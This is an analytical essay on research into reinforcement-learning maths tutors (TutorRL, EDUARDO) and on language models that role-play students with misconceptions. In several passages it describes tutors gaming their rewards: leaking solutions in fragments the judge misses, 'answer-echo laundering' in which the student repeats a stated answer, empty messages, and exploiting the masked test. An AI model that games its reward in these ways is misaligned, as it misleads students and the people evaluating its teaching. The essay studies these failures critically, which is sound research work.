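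The tutor in this example of good teaching gives away a wrong answer, 81. In the paper's example of bad teaching on the same problem, DeepSeek V3 does all the work for the student but reaches the correct answer, 6561. The solve-rate term would probably have penalized the first dialogue, since a student who has just agreed on 81 is likely to write 81 in the test. The judges might well have accepted it, because the tone is friendly, the messages are short and the student takes part throughout. One transcript can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a reader who looks for the manner of good tutoring can easily miss an error in the mathematics. A judge model that isn't told to check the mathematics can presumably miss it too.

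Macina and colleagues, some of whom also worked on TutorRL, later replaced the adjustable penalty with two pass-or-fail conditions, one of which requires the tutor's statements to be correct. When they re-tested the released TutorRL model, it gave away the answer in most dialogues. This suggests that the low leakage in the original evaluation depends a lot on who measures it and how.

Anyone can download that model. Its page, eth-nlped's *TutorRL-7B*, lists interactive maths tutoring among the intended uses and describes the model as trained to withhold final solutions when this helps learning. Every training dialogue included an instruction not to reveal the answer, but the sample code on the page sends the model a learner's question without that instruction. The paper, by contrast, calls for safeguards and user testing before the model is used with real students.

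### What the student contributes and what the judges contribute

The reward combines a student's test score with judges' verdicts, so it isn't clear which of them improved the teaching. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained one tutor without the test score, leaving only the judges' verdicts and the small terms for tidiness. This tutor can be compared fairly directly with the one from the λ = 0 run, which had no penalty from the judges.

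Without the solve-rate term, leakage fell to 3.4%, lower than at λ = 1.5. The tutor also averaged 3.9 over single turns and 3.1 over dialogues on Ped-RM, a separate model that the researchers used to rate teaching quality but not to train the tutor. When the tutor was trained on the student's score with no penalty, its Ped-RM rating was negative. So the tutor's restraint came from the judges, and rewarding the student's score worked against it.

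Without the student's score in the reward, the trained tutor raised the solve rate by only 7.6 points, less than the 11.3 points it achieved before any training. This is partly because the tutor leaked less. But the judges also did not reward it for being correct or for helping the student make progress, and a tutor that asks short, pleasant questions until the conversation ends should score well on both judge prompts.

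Adding the solve-rate term with λ = 1.5 raises the gain from 7.6 to 21.2 points, while leakage rises only from 3.4 to 5.4%. Even if every leaking dialogue had taken the student from never solving the problem to always solving it, leakage would account for at most 5.4 of the 21.2 points. At least 15.8 points, about twice the gain of the tutor trained by judges alone, must therefore come from dialogues that the evaluation judge passed as free of leakage.

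This is the paper's best evidence that a tutor can learn something from a simulated student's test results that it doesn't learn from judges. The tutor may have learned to choose more useful hints or make fewer mathematical errors, either of which would be real progress. It may also have learned to give away solutions in fragments that the judge doesn't flag, which would raise the score too. Because the student could see the conversation during its test, the result can't distinguish between these explanations. Macina and colleagues likewise found that the reward for learning gains in their own system did not by itself distinguish teaching from telling the student the answer.

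The phrase "trained on student outcomes" therefore describes only half of TutorRL. A judge prompt is used to discourage the tutor from giving answers away, and the result will be about as good as the prompt's definition of giving an answer away. The simulated student keeps the tutor from satisfying the judges with empty questions. Both are necessary, but only the judge prompt has much to do with what people usually mean by good pedagogy.

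### Comparison with learning from stored dialogues

Reinforcement learning is slower and less stable than simpler methods, so the researchers also trained two tutors on stored dialogues. These came from the untrained tutor, which held eight conversations about each of 3,000 problems. One tutor learned through supervised fine-tuning to imitate about 14,000 accepted examples. The second was trained with MDPO, a version of direct preference optimization for multi-turn conversations, on 36,000 pairs of dialogues in which one had earned a higher reward than the other.

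Both methods reduced leakage and improved the teaching scores, but the student did about as well as with the untrained tutor, and often worse than with the tutors trained by reinforcement learning. The amount of data seems fair for the comparison, since the stored collection held about 24,000 dialogues, more than a TutorRL run uses. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues attribute part of reinforcement learning's advantage to practice on the tutor's own conversations, where it has to respond to the results of its current behavior. The stored dialogues contain only situations that the original model's behavior led to.

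A tutor also has to stay competent in the subject. The researchers measured this with MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and two sets of mathematics problems. The reinforcement-learning tutor in this comparison used λ = 1 and a stricter form of the penalty.

| Tutor | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 77.9% | 86.8% | 75.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 77.3% | 86.1% | 73.6% |
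| Reinforcement learning with planning notes | 77.1% | 85.3% | 76.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.3% | 79.5% | 66.0% |
| Preference training | 78.0% | 87.0% | 76.4% |

Reinforcement learning left these abilities nearly intact, while supervised fine-tuning lowered the model's mathematics scores by seven to nine points. Preference training preserved them at least as well as reinforcement learning did, so this benefit isn't specific to training against a student. The contrast with supervised fine-tuning may also be partly due to its learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights and was forty times as high as in reinforcement learning. On another test of problem solving, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.79 for the tutor trained with λ = 0.75, so not every setting preserved these abilities as well as the one in the table.

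That other test is part of MathTutorBench, a benchmark with nine tasks for maths tutors. In four of the tasks the model writes a tutor's reply, which wins if Ped-RM rates it above a human teacher's. Two of the four test scaffolding, which means giving just enough support for the learner to take the next step, and two test following teaching instructions. The table gives the share of comparisons each model won on the ordinary and harder versions of each task. The last column scores how well each model finds the student's mistake.

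| Tutor | Scaffolding (ordinary / hard) | Teaching instructions (ordinary / hard) | Locating the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37 / 0.45 | 0.60 / 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.64 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Preference training | 0.37 / 0.47 | 0.60 / 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Reinforcement learning, λ = 0 | 0.39 / 0.48 | 0.62 / 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Reinforcement learning, λ = 0.75 | 0.48 / 0.54 | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.36 |
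| Reinforcement learning, λ = 1.25 | 0.57 / 0.61 | 0.72 / 0.69 | 0.35 |

The replies improve as the penalty grows, which fits the finding that the judges caused the improvement in manner. Supervised fine-tuning still scores best on ordinary scaffolding. The tutor trained with λ = 0 gave away the solution in 89.5% of its own conversations, yet its replies here rate slightly above those of the untrained model. A benchmark that scores single replies in prepared situations evidently misses much of what a tutor does when it runs the whole conversation.

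The last column is more worrying for the method. All three reinforcement-learning runs left the tutor slightly worse at locating a student's mistake, while supervised fine-tuning made it better at this. In one transcript, a tutor with planning notes does diagnose an error. The student has misjudged the farthest point on a six-by-six grid, and the tutor asks it to check that distance again. But if a clear route through the problem raises the student's score whatever the student had misunderstood, the tutor can earn its reward without diagnosing the error.

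## Testing the student on a new problem without the tutor's words

TutorRL's tutor can raise its reward by giving the answer away, so Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had to add a penalty and find the right size for it. For EDUARDO, Macina and colleagues changed the test instead. After the dialogue, the student gets a new problem of the same kind, and its input contains its own half of the conversation but not the tutor's. The student therefore can't look up a solution the tutor stated. This alone didn't stop the tutor from giving away solutions, so EDUARDO also penalizes any dialogue in which the tutor does so or gets the mathematics wrong.

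The researchers describe the design as three conditions. "Transfer" means the test problem differs from the tutored one. "Student-notes-only" means the student takes the test with only what it wrote itself. "Cost of telling" covers the two rules about the tutor's conduct, which they call gates. They draw on research on human learning, particularly the finding that people learn more from what they produce themselves than from what they read. It's less obvious that this finding applies to a frozen language model.

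### Writing and checking the new problems

Macina and colleagues started with 10,000 training problems and 500 test problems from BigMath, a collection that TutorRL also draws on. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each problem with different numbers, a new story or both, while keeping the structure of the solution. One original gives *m* as a root of x² − 2x − 7 = 0 and asks for m² − 2m + 1. The quickest way to solve it is to notice that m² − 2m must equal 7, so the answer is 8. In the new version, *r* is a root of x² − 5x − 4 = 0 and the student has to find r² − 5r + 10. The student can get the answer, 14, by using the same shortcut but not by remembering the 8.

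Gemini then solved its own new problem in a fresh session, without seeing the intended answer. The researchers kept the problem only if Gemini's answer matched the intended one, and allowed up to three new attempts after a mismatch. Llama 3.1 8B, which plays EDUARDO's student, then tried both versions sixteen times each. The researchers rejected a new problem if the student already solved it more than 75% of the time, or if its solve rates on the two versions differed by more than 37.5 percentage points (six answers out of sixteen).

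Of the original problems, 98.8% got a new version that passed. For the rest, the student takes the test on the original problem. After the researchers removed pairs containing a problem that the student never solved or solved more than 90% of the time, 8,671 pairs remained, with 8,238 for training and 433 for testing. In the training pairs, the student solves 28.9% of the originals and 28.0% of the new versions on average, so the rewriting didn't make the problems harder overall. The correlation between the two solve rates is a decent 0.65, although the researchers had already removed the pairs with the largest differences.

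If Gemini makes the same mistake twice, a wrong answer gets through. Matching answers also don't prove that the two problems need the same method, and comparing solve rates gives only indirect evidence that they do.

Some pairs of problems are also very close. In one original, the task is to find the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, which is 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 × 17. The new version uses 34,034, which is 2 × 7 × 11 × 13 × 17. A student that wrote out the first factorization has already written four of the five new factors. This is near transfer in a strict sense, and the student could do well on such a pair without learning how to factorize.

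### What the student can still see

In the masked post-test, a program replaces each of the tutor's messages with the placeholder "(hidden)". The student's messages stay where they were, so the input still looks like an ordinary conversation. During the test, the student can refer only to what it wrote itself.

The tutor can therefore affect the result only through what it gets the student to write. Suppose that, in the example with the root *m*, the tutor explains that m² − 2m equals 7, and the student replies "OK, thanks". The student then faces the problem about *r* without the explanation, no better prepared than before. If the tutor instead asks what the equation implies about m² − 2m, the student may write that it equals 7 and that adding 1 gives 8. The student still has that line when it faces the new problem, and can imitate it.

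But the student may also reply to the explanation with "I see, m² − 2m = 7, so the answer is 8". The same line survives masking, although the tutor did all the reasoning. Masking removes the tutor's messages but leaves the ideas that the student copied from them. Macina and colleagues saw tutors exploit this during development by stating the answer and asking the student to repeat it, a trick they call "answer-echo laundering". This works easily on the student because its prompt recommends collaborating with the teacher, who has more experience in maths. Chat models also often restate an explanation without being asked.

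The researchers also saw tutors send messages with no content while the student improved by trying again on its own. To catch such behavior, they read conversations and had a separate judge model estimate how much of the work the student had done independently.

### The two gates

The judge model during training is Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. It is given the dialogue as the student saw it, the problem, and the correct answer. It votes three times on each gate, and the majority vote determines the result.

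The no-handover gate rejects a dialogue if the tutor states the final answer before the student has, names the key method before the student has attempted anything, or lays out the whole solution and leaves only arithmetic. The same rules apply to hints phrased as questions, so "what do you get when you factor out x?" counts as naming the step. This should catch more of the leading questions that TutorRL's judges missed. After the student has made an attempt, the tutor may name the method and demonstrate it on a different example.

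The factual-correctness gate rejects false statements, but it also rejects a tutor that calls a correct step wrong, approves a wrong one, or leaves a student's mistake uncorrected at the end. The TutorRL dialogue in which tutor and student agree on 81 instead of 6561 should fail here. The gate also covers garbled output, tutors that never engage with the problem, and "dictated speech", in which the tutor gets the student to repeat content that the tutor supplied. This last check is the rule against answer-echo laundering, and it depends on the judge noticing that a student's sentence came from the tutor.

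### From test answers to a reward

EDUARDO measures improvement with the normalized gain, which physics teachers have long used to compare courses:

$$\Delta = \frac{p_{\text{post}} - p_{\text{pre}}}{1 - p_{\text{pre}}}$$

Here *p*_pre is the student's solve rate on the new problem before the dialogue, and *p*_post is its solve rate on the same problem afterwards. The denominator is the most the student could have gained. Hake's *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort* gives the example of a class that goes from 44% to 63%, gaining 19 points out of a possible 56, for a normalized gain of 0.34.

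If a student gets 4 of 16 test answers right before the dialogue and 8 after it, its score rises from 0.25 to 0.5. The normalized gain is this increase of 0.25 divided by the largest possible increase, 0.75, which gives 0.33. Macina and colleagues say that normalizing makes a gain on a hard problem worth as much as one on an easy problem. That's true if "gain" means a share of the possible improvement. But going from 12 right answers to 14 gives a normalized gain of 0.5, so two extra right answers on an easy problem can count for more than four on a hard one.

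The formula works badly for losses. A student who falls from 12 right answers to 8 would score −1, while one who falls from 4 to none would score only −0.33, though both lost four. *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016) lists this lopsidedness among the measure's known faults, since individual scores can range from minus infinity to 1. *Content Sequencing and its Impact on Student Learning in Electromagnetism* (2019) describes one remedy, Marx and Cummings's normalized change, which divides a loss by the pre-test score, so the fall from 12 to 8 scores −0.33. EDUARDO uses the plain difference, which is −0.25 for the same fall.

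The reward for a dialogue is then

$$R = \begin{cases} \Delta \cdot \gamma & \text{if the dialogue passes both gates and } \Delta > 0 \\ \Delta & \text{if it passes both gates and } \Delta \leq 0 \\ -0.2 & \text{if it fails either gate} \end{cases}$$

where Δ is the plain difference in the case of a loss. The factor γ reduces the reward for wordy tutors. It equals 1 as long as the tutor stays within 150 tokens of visible text and 512 tokens of private thinking per turn. A turn twice as long as either limit counts half on that score. Longer turns weigh more in the average, so the tutor can't make up for a lecture by adding a few short messages.

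The made-up dialogues below all concern the same problem, which the student solved in 4 of 16 attempts before tutoring. The tutor stays within the length limits in every dialogue.

| What happens | Correct afterwards (of 16) | Gates | Gain or loss | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tutor guides the student well | 8 | Pass | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| The student makes no progress | 4 | Pass | 0 | 0 |
| The tutor confuses the student | 2 | Pass | −0.125 | −0.125 |
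| The tutor tells the solution and the student copies it down | 12 | Fail | +0.67 | −0.2 |

In the last row, the student's excellent result has no effect on the reward, but in TutorRL a high enough test score can outweigh the penalty. This is why Macina and colleagues could use the same setting for tutors with 4 to 27 billion parameters. A dialogue that passes the gates can still earn less than one that fails if the student's solve rate drops by more than 0.2. That can't happen on most training problems, because the student's median solve rate starts at only 0.19.

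### How noisy one test is

Sixteen answers give only a rough estimate of how well the student can do. If the true solve rate after a dialogue is *p*, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{16}}$$

which comes to 0.125 at a solve rate of one half. That's two answers out of sixteen. When the student started at 0.25, dividing by 0.75 turns this into an error of 0.17 in the gain. The dialogue that earned 0.33 could easily have earned 0.17 or 0.5 with no change in the teaching. The pre-test has an error too, but all sixteen dialogues about a problem share it.

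Comparing two dialogues therefore gives little evidence of which contained the better teaching. Chance errors largely cancel over the 25,600 dialogues of a run, so training can still pick up a habit that helps the student slightly, but only slowly. The gates give a much clearer signal. At an average gain of about 0.25, passing them instead of failing raises the reward by 0.45, nearly three times the error in one gain. A tutor probably learns what the judge rejects long before it learns which of two reasonable hints works better.

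Chance also raises the average gain slightly, because the formula enlarges gains but not losses. For a student whose true solve rate stays at one half, the expected result is about +0.05 instead of zero. The effect is smaller at the lower solve rates typical of these problems, but it's another reason to be cautious about small gains.

### Removing one condition at a time

To find out what each condition does, Macina and colleagues trained their smallest tutor (4 billion parameters) four times. One run used the full recipe, and the others each left out one condition. In the run without near transfer, the student took its masked test on the tutored problem. They then tested all four tutors on 494 other problems with the same simulated student and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to check for leakage. The last column gives Ped-RM's rating of single replies in MathDial conversations.

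| Training run | Gain on the new problem | Dialogues with leakage | Ped-RM on MathDial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 0.25 | 31% | 7.92 |
| Without gates | 0.23 | 61% | 6.10 |
| Without masking | 0.24 | 13% (unreliable) | 6.48 |
| Without near transfer | 0.23 | 47% | 5.25 |

The gains in the first column are practically identical, with a margin of error of about 0.04 each, but they don't reflect how often the tutor gave away the solution. The tutor trained without gates did so twice as often as the one trained with the full recipe, even though the prompt for every run forbade the tutor to state the final answer first.

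Macina and colleagues attribute this to the student's limits. Llama 3.1 8B improves by about 0.24 on the new problem whether it worked out the solution to the old problem or copied it, so telling the answer neither raises nor lowers the reward. If dialogues in which the tutor tells the answer do as well on average as those in which it guides the student, the advantages for telling average out to zero, and training doesn't change how often the tutor tells the answer.

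Equal averages across four separate runs are only indirect evidence for that. A more direct comparison is EDUARDO's 14-billion-parameter tutor before and after training. Training reduced the share of dialogues in which it handed over the solution from 98% to 32%, while the student's gain barely changed, from 0.19 to 0.21. However, a quarter of the untrained tutor's dialogues were cut short, which may have somewhat lowered the student's gain before training.

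In the same comparison, the student's gain on the *tutored* problem, again with the tutor's words hidden, rose from 0.20 to 0.43. So telling the student the solution can produce a low score on a masked test of the old problem, presumably because the student hadn't written the solution down. This seems to conflict with the run without near transfer, in which the tutor trained on such a test and still leaked in 47% of dialogues. Possibly this tutor learned to get the answer into the student's own messages. An untrained tutor has no reason to do that, but it's an easy way to raise the score when the test repeats the tutored problem. The gates were active during that run, so either the training judge missed many of these cases or the penalty was too weak to prevent them.

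Some of the gain may not come from teaching. The untrained 4-billion-parameter tutor often thought for so long that it used up its allowance before writing anything, and 70% of its messages reached the student empty. The student still gained 0.10. Writing a few attempts at a similar problem evidently helps this student even when most of the tutor's messages are empty, so the tutor accounts for perhaps 0.15 of the 0.25 gained with the full recipe.

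Ped-RM does separate the four runs. However, Zhang, Ross and colleagues point out in *When Help is Unhelpful* that the benchmark's scoring model learned to prefer replies that support the student over replies that give away the answer. A lower rating for a tutor that leaks more therefore partly repeats the leakage result. Leakage can't fully explain the ratings, because the tutor trained without near transfer leaked less than the one trained without gates but still got the lowest rating. On Eedi, a second set of conversations, removing any condition also lowered the Ped-RM rating, but the tutor trained without gates beat the human teacher in 74% of comparisons, slightly more than the 72% for the tutor trained with the full recipe.

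The low leakage without masking should not count in favour of dropping the mask. In that run, 40% of the dialogues hit the length limit and 27% of the tutor's messages reached the student empty, so they couldn't leak anything. We therefore can't tell from this run how masking affects leakage. Without masking, the tutor also wrote more than three times as much private thinking per MathDial reply as with the full recipe. Macina and colleagues suggest that this is because masking makes it pointless for the tutor to work out the whole solution. The problems with the run weaken that explanation, and they concede that its overlong thinking confuses the comparison.

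The ablation also used one model size, one random seed and one checkpoint per run. The margins of error reflect which problems were in the test, not how much the results would change if someone repeated the training. A difference of 30 percentage points in leakage is probably real, but the gap between 6.10 and 6.48 on Ped-RM may not be. Macina and colleagues acknowledge that the ablation shows which behavior each condition affects, not that every condition is necessary.

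The gates also don't stop leakage altogether. With the full recipe, the smallest tutor still leaked in 31% of dialogues. The largest leaked in 9%, the same as before training. The gates clearly matter when a model often gives away answers, but the largest model already mostly avoided doing so.

### Which teaching moves grew and which disappeared

The researchers also compared how the largest tutor taught before and after training. Each version took over from the human tutor for a few turns at 100 moments in real tutoring sessions, with a plain prompt that asked only for good tutoring. Gemini 3.1 Pro then sorted each of the model's actions into one of 13 types, which Zhang and colleagues had developed for their benchmark, TutorMoments.

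| Teaching move | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking for justification | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Explaining | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Praise, check-ins and confirming answers | 1.7% | 2.0% |

The trained model explains less and supplies fewer answers because the gates penalize much of both. It also asks for justification more often, although the reward doesn't explicitly include this. In one session, a student had to say which of two sequences was arithmetic: Katie's, which adds 2 each time, or Tom's, which doubles. The untrained model explained the difference and told the student which option to choose. The trained model asked what the key difference was, and the student explained it.

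This makes sense when the test hides the tutor's words. If the student has written that an arithmetic sequence adds the same amount each time, it can reuse that sentence on the next problem. It would no longer have the tutor's explanation, and a bare result such as 18 would be useless once the numbers change. Macina and colleagues therefore treat the shift as something the training discovered.

The tutor's training prompt partly suggested this approach, though. It told the tutor that students should make the decisions as well as do the calculations, and that they remember best what they work out and put into their own words. Training rewarded dialogues written under these instructions, so the tutor may have kept the habit after the instructions were removed. A training run with a bare prompt would show how much the learning gain contributes on its own. The ablation can't show this, because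 the researchers counted the moves for the largest tutor but removed the conditions only from the smallest.

Guiding questions increased by even more percentage points than requests for justification, but they have drawbacks as well as benefits. Zhang and colleagues define them as leading questions that steer the student towards a particular answer without demanding independent reasoning. In another session, the student had to triple 6 to get the next term of a sequence. The trained tutor asked for the second term, then for the rule, then what to do with the 6. The student answered every question correctly but had little left to think about.

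Assigning independent work, which lets the student try alone, fell to 0.0% of the tutor's actions. Teachers gradually withdraw support so that the pupil will need less of it later, but EDUARDO's episodes end after one problem and a test, so the tutor is never rewarded for that later independence. The student will work alone on the test anyway, and a sentence the student wrote with help is worth as much there as one written without it.

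Stepping back is also risky, because the dialogue fails the correctness gate if the student makes a mistake while working alone and the conversation ends before anyone corrects it. Asking another question is safer, and it doesn't count against the length limits, which apply to each message rather than the whole conversation. In tests with the training student, the largest tutor averaged 9.5 messages per dialogue after training, up from 7.1, with a maximum of 11. It ended 53% of the conversations itself, down from 82%, and the rest ran until the turn limit stopped them.

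Ordinary language models also rarely leave students to work alone. *TutorMoments* (2026), a benchmark announcement from the research institute Ai2, reports that human tutors let students work alone much more often than models do, even when a prompt tells the models when to help and when to hold back. With such a prompt, the models mostly ask students to explain their answers. EDUARDO's training pushed its tutor in the same direction and removed the little independent work that remained.

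Praise and reassurance stayed at about 2% for a related reason. Llama 3.1 8B doesn't give up when discouraged, so encouragement can't raise its test score much, and training gave the tutor no incentive to offer more.

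## Checking whether simulated misconceptions behave like real ones

Llama 3.1 8B's mistakes may differ from a child's. This matters more than obvious differences such as its indifference to praise, because the reward depends on whether the tutor can correct those mistakes.

A misconception is a stable rule that produces wrong answers. A child who writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 has added the numerators and then the denominators, and will probably say that 1/4 + 1/5 is 2/9. A teacher who knows the rule can predict the next mistake, which isn't possible with a careless slip. Brown and Burton developed this idea in 1978, describing many arithmetic errors as small faults in an otherwise correct procedure.

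A simulated student with a misconception should give the wrong answers that the misconception leads to, and it should keep applying the misconception until the tutor addresses it. A model can give all the expected wrong answers and still drop the misconception as soon as anyone objects. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* describes a large body of research on misconceptions, but most of that research trains models to predict students' errors, which doesn't show how long a misconception lasts once a tutor starts talking.

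### Giving the right wrong answer

*MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) turns 101 misconceptions from the education literature into short programs. One program borrows in subtraction without reducing the next digit. For 408 − 384, it correctly gets 4 in the units column and borrows to get 10 − 8 = 2 in the tens. It then fails to reduce the 4 in the hundreds column to 3, so it answers 124 instead of 24. For 561 − 526, it answers 45 instead of 35. These programs let researchers work out what a student who always followed the rule would answer on any of 498 types of problem, including word problems.

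One study described a misconception to nine language models and asked for the answer a student with that misconception would give. On average, the models gave that answer 32.3% of the time, although they could solve 65.7% of the problems. Llama 3.1 8B, the student in TutorRL and EDUARDO, gave it only 6.7% of the time. Models did better when they saw one example of the student's mistake instead of a description. On a new type of problem, the average was 40.5%, and Llama 3.1 8B reached 17.7%. Adding the student's working raised these figures to 46.5% and 29.4%. A persona prompt that only describes a misconception is therefore a poor way to make a model reproduce it, especially a small model.

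The programs are more consistent than children, though. Chen and colleagues call misconceptions remarkably stable, but the study they cite beside this claim found that understanding fractions predicts later maths achievement, which doesn't show that a child repeats the same faulty rule from day to day.

In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared simulated students with real ones. They had ten models role-play classes of American 4th, 8th and 12th graders at four skill levels, answering 631 multiple-choice questions from the national assessment. The simulations predicted quite well which questions students would find hard. For the best single model, the correlation with real success rates reached 0.78 in grade 12. But the most popular wrong answer in the simulated class matched the real one on only about 31 to 47% of questions.

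Acquaye and colleagues give chance as 25% for questions with four options and 20% for those with five, but these figures include the right answer as a possible wrong answer. A random choice among only the wrong options would match 33% or 25% of the time, so the worst of these models may be doing no better than guessing. In Liu and colleagues' test, where models answered without role-playing, the match was 49 to 59%. The questions were different, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of role-play, but nothing here suggests that role-play makes errors more realistic.

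Models that were weaker at mathematics mostly predicted success rates better, which supports using a weak model as the student, but the pattern isn't reliable. Llama 3.1 8B answered 81% of the questions correctly by itself, compared with 93% for Qwen2.5-32B, yet Llama's simulations correlated less well with real results in every grade.

Errors can also look convincing individually but still form an unrealistic mixture. For *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (Keramati, Cao and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers read 401 faulty programs without knowing which ones students had written. They judged 83.7% of the model's programs to be human-written and rated its errors as more plausible than the students'. The paper doesn't report how often they correctly identified students' programs as human-written, so the 83.7% may partly reflect a tendency to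 answer "human".

The mixture of errors was clearly different:

| Type of error | Students | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty condition | 24.9% | 46.4% |
| Off by one, or a missed edge case | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| No single named type, including several faults at once | 28.3% | 7.1% |

The prompts asked for exactly one error per program, which explains part of the difference. Keramati and colleagues call the result an idealized novice, useful for isolating one misconception at a time. A tutor trained only on such students would rarely encounter one with two misconceptions at once.

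### Keeping the misconception until teaching addresses it

A simulated student may improve after help without learning as people do. StudentSim's responsiveness measure, for example, counts how often a simulator reaches the correct answer after guidance, so a model that corrected itself after any remark would score well. Testing whether the content of the help matters requires varying that content while holding everything else fixed.

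Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, ran this test. They told a model that it was a student learning maths, gave it a problem and a wrong answer, and said that it believed the answer was correct. A teacher then commented and asked what the student now thought. The comment came in three versions:

- Targeted feedback addresses the misconception behind the wrong answer.
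- Misaligned feedback addresses a different misconception that is plausible for the topic.
- Generic feedback is always "That's not the right answer. Can you try again?"

Suppose the problem is 182 − 125 and the student answers 63, having taken the smaller digit from the larger in each column. A targeted comment would explain borrowing, while a misaligned one might warn against some other subtraction error. A student who really has the misconception should change the answer to 57 after the comment about borrowing, but usually not after other comments. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote the targeted and misaligned comments under the same instructions to keep the comparison fair. Each comment had to be one to three sentences long and couldn't reveal the answer.

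Do and colleagues call a change to the correct answer a flip. If *F*_T, *F*_M and *F*_G are the shares of flips after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback, the Selective Flip Score is

$$\text{SFS} = F_T - \frac{F_M + F_G}{2}$$

The score is 1 if the student always flips after targeted feedback and never otherwise, and 0 if targeted feedback works no better than the average of the other two. For Llama 3.1 8B on problems from MalruleLib, the rate was 0.73 for targeted feedback and 0.68 and 0.59 for the other two. The latter two average 0.635, so the score is 0.73 − 0.635 = 0.095, which the paper reports as 0.09.

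The researchers tested seven models on problems from MalruleLib and from Eedi, a British source of multiple-choice maths questions with labels for the misconceptions behind the wrong options. The table shows the results with the basic prompt.

| Model | *F*_T | *F*_M | *F*_G | SFS, MalruleLib | SFS, Eedi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
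| Qwen3 4B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3 80B Instruct | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 80B Thinking | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

(The three flip rates are for MalruleLib.)

Even the Llama scores are less encouraging than they look. The formula can be rearranged as

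$$\text{SFS} = (F_T - F_M) + \frac{F_M - F_G}{2}$$

The first bracket measures the effect of diagnosing the right misconception, and the second measures the effect of saying anything specific. For Llama 3.3 70B the brackets are 0.02 and 0.16, so four fifths of its score comes from responding to detailed comments, whether they are right or wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, a correct diagnosis adds 0.05.

Prompting didn't help much. When the researchers told the models to consider whether the feedback connected to their approach to the problem, the Llama scores on MalruleLib rose to 0.14, mainly because generic feedback worked less often. The other models' scores hardly changed.

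One objection is that the prompt gave the model only a wrong answer, not the misconception behind it, and several misconceptions can lead to the same wrong answer. Do and colleagues partly address this with a version in which the model explains its wrong answer before the teacher responds. Several of the stronger models gave explanations that fitted the intended misconceptions well, but they abandoned those misconceptions just as readily, and the scores stayed low.

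A stronger objection is that the paper reports no flip rates for children to compare with the simulator's. Real children wouldn't score 1, because some would correct a slip after hearing only "try again" and others wouldn't understand the targeted comment. So we don't know what score a faithful simulator should have, although it's hard to believe that children do equally well whatever the teacher says.

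### Solving the problem again

A model that changes its answer whenever a teacher objects might just be agreeing. To check this, a judge model sorted the responses into six types. It rarely found "sycophantic flips", in which a student switches to the right answer without engaging with the comment. Most responses to all three kinds of feedback gave the right answer with a sensible explanation.

In one example, the problem is to solve |*x* + 1| = −14 for *x*, which has no solution because an absolute value can't be negative. The student answered 13. In the misaligned version, the teacher warned against splitting up the terms inside the bars, which is valid advice but doesn't address the student's mistake. Qwen3 80B Thinking, playing the student, replied that it had forgotten that an absolute value can never be negative, so there was no solution, though the teacher hadn't mentioned this. The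 model had solved the problem from its own knowledge and presented the result as a response to the comment.

This explains why more capable models score worse. A model that can solve a problem needs only a hint that its assigned answer is wrong, and almost any comment from a teacher gives that hint. A weaker model sometimes fails when it tries the problem again, so what the teacher says can make some difference. Size alone isn't the cause, since Qwen3 4B is half the size of Llama 3.1 8B and abandons its assigned answer almost every time.

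Do and colleagues support this with a strong negative correlation between ability and SFS. But they measure ability by the flip rate after generic feedback, and the SFS formula subtracts half of that rate, so some negative correlation is built in. The absolute-value example and the nearly equal flip rates are better evidence.

Models also correct mistakes when no teacher has objected. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models a student's flawed working without the final answer and told them to continue it without correcting anything. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the student's wrong answer 21.6% of the time and the correct answer 70.4% of the time. The less capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the student's wrong answer 40.0% of the time and the correct answer 34.4% of the time.

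When a model does reach an assigned wrong answer, its working may contain no misconception for a tutor to correct. Ikram and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 for working that would lead a seventh-grader to answer 4 on a problem about plastic spoons. The model set up the right equation, found the correct answer of 10, and then subtracted 6 without justification.

Ikram and colleagues had more success with a small model. After they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on flawed solutions, it continued to the student's wrong answer 70.2% of the time and to the correct answer 4.6% of the time. But GPT-3.5 had written those "student" solutions for the MathDial dataset, so the small model had learned to preserve another model's errors, which may or may not match the errors children make.

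### What a tutor would learn from such a student

If a role-playing student sets the reward, a tutor has little reason to find out what the student has misunderstood. When gpt-oss-120b plays the student, it reaches the right answer 93% of the time after being told "try again" and 96% of the time after a correct diagnosis. With Llama 3.1 8B, generic feedback is about four fifths as effective as a correct diagnosis, and a wrong diagnosis is more than nine tenths as effective.

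The difference is hard to detect in a single comparison. Suppose a student with Llama 3.1 8B's flip rates answers sixteen test questions after one comment. On average, it will get 11.7 right after a correct diagnosis, 10.9 after a wrong one and 9.4 after generic feedback ("try again"). A correct diagnosis therefore leads to 2.3 more right answers than generic feedback, and less than one more than a wrong diagnosis. Chance typically moves the difference between two such results by about 2.7.

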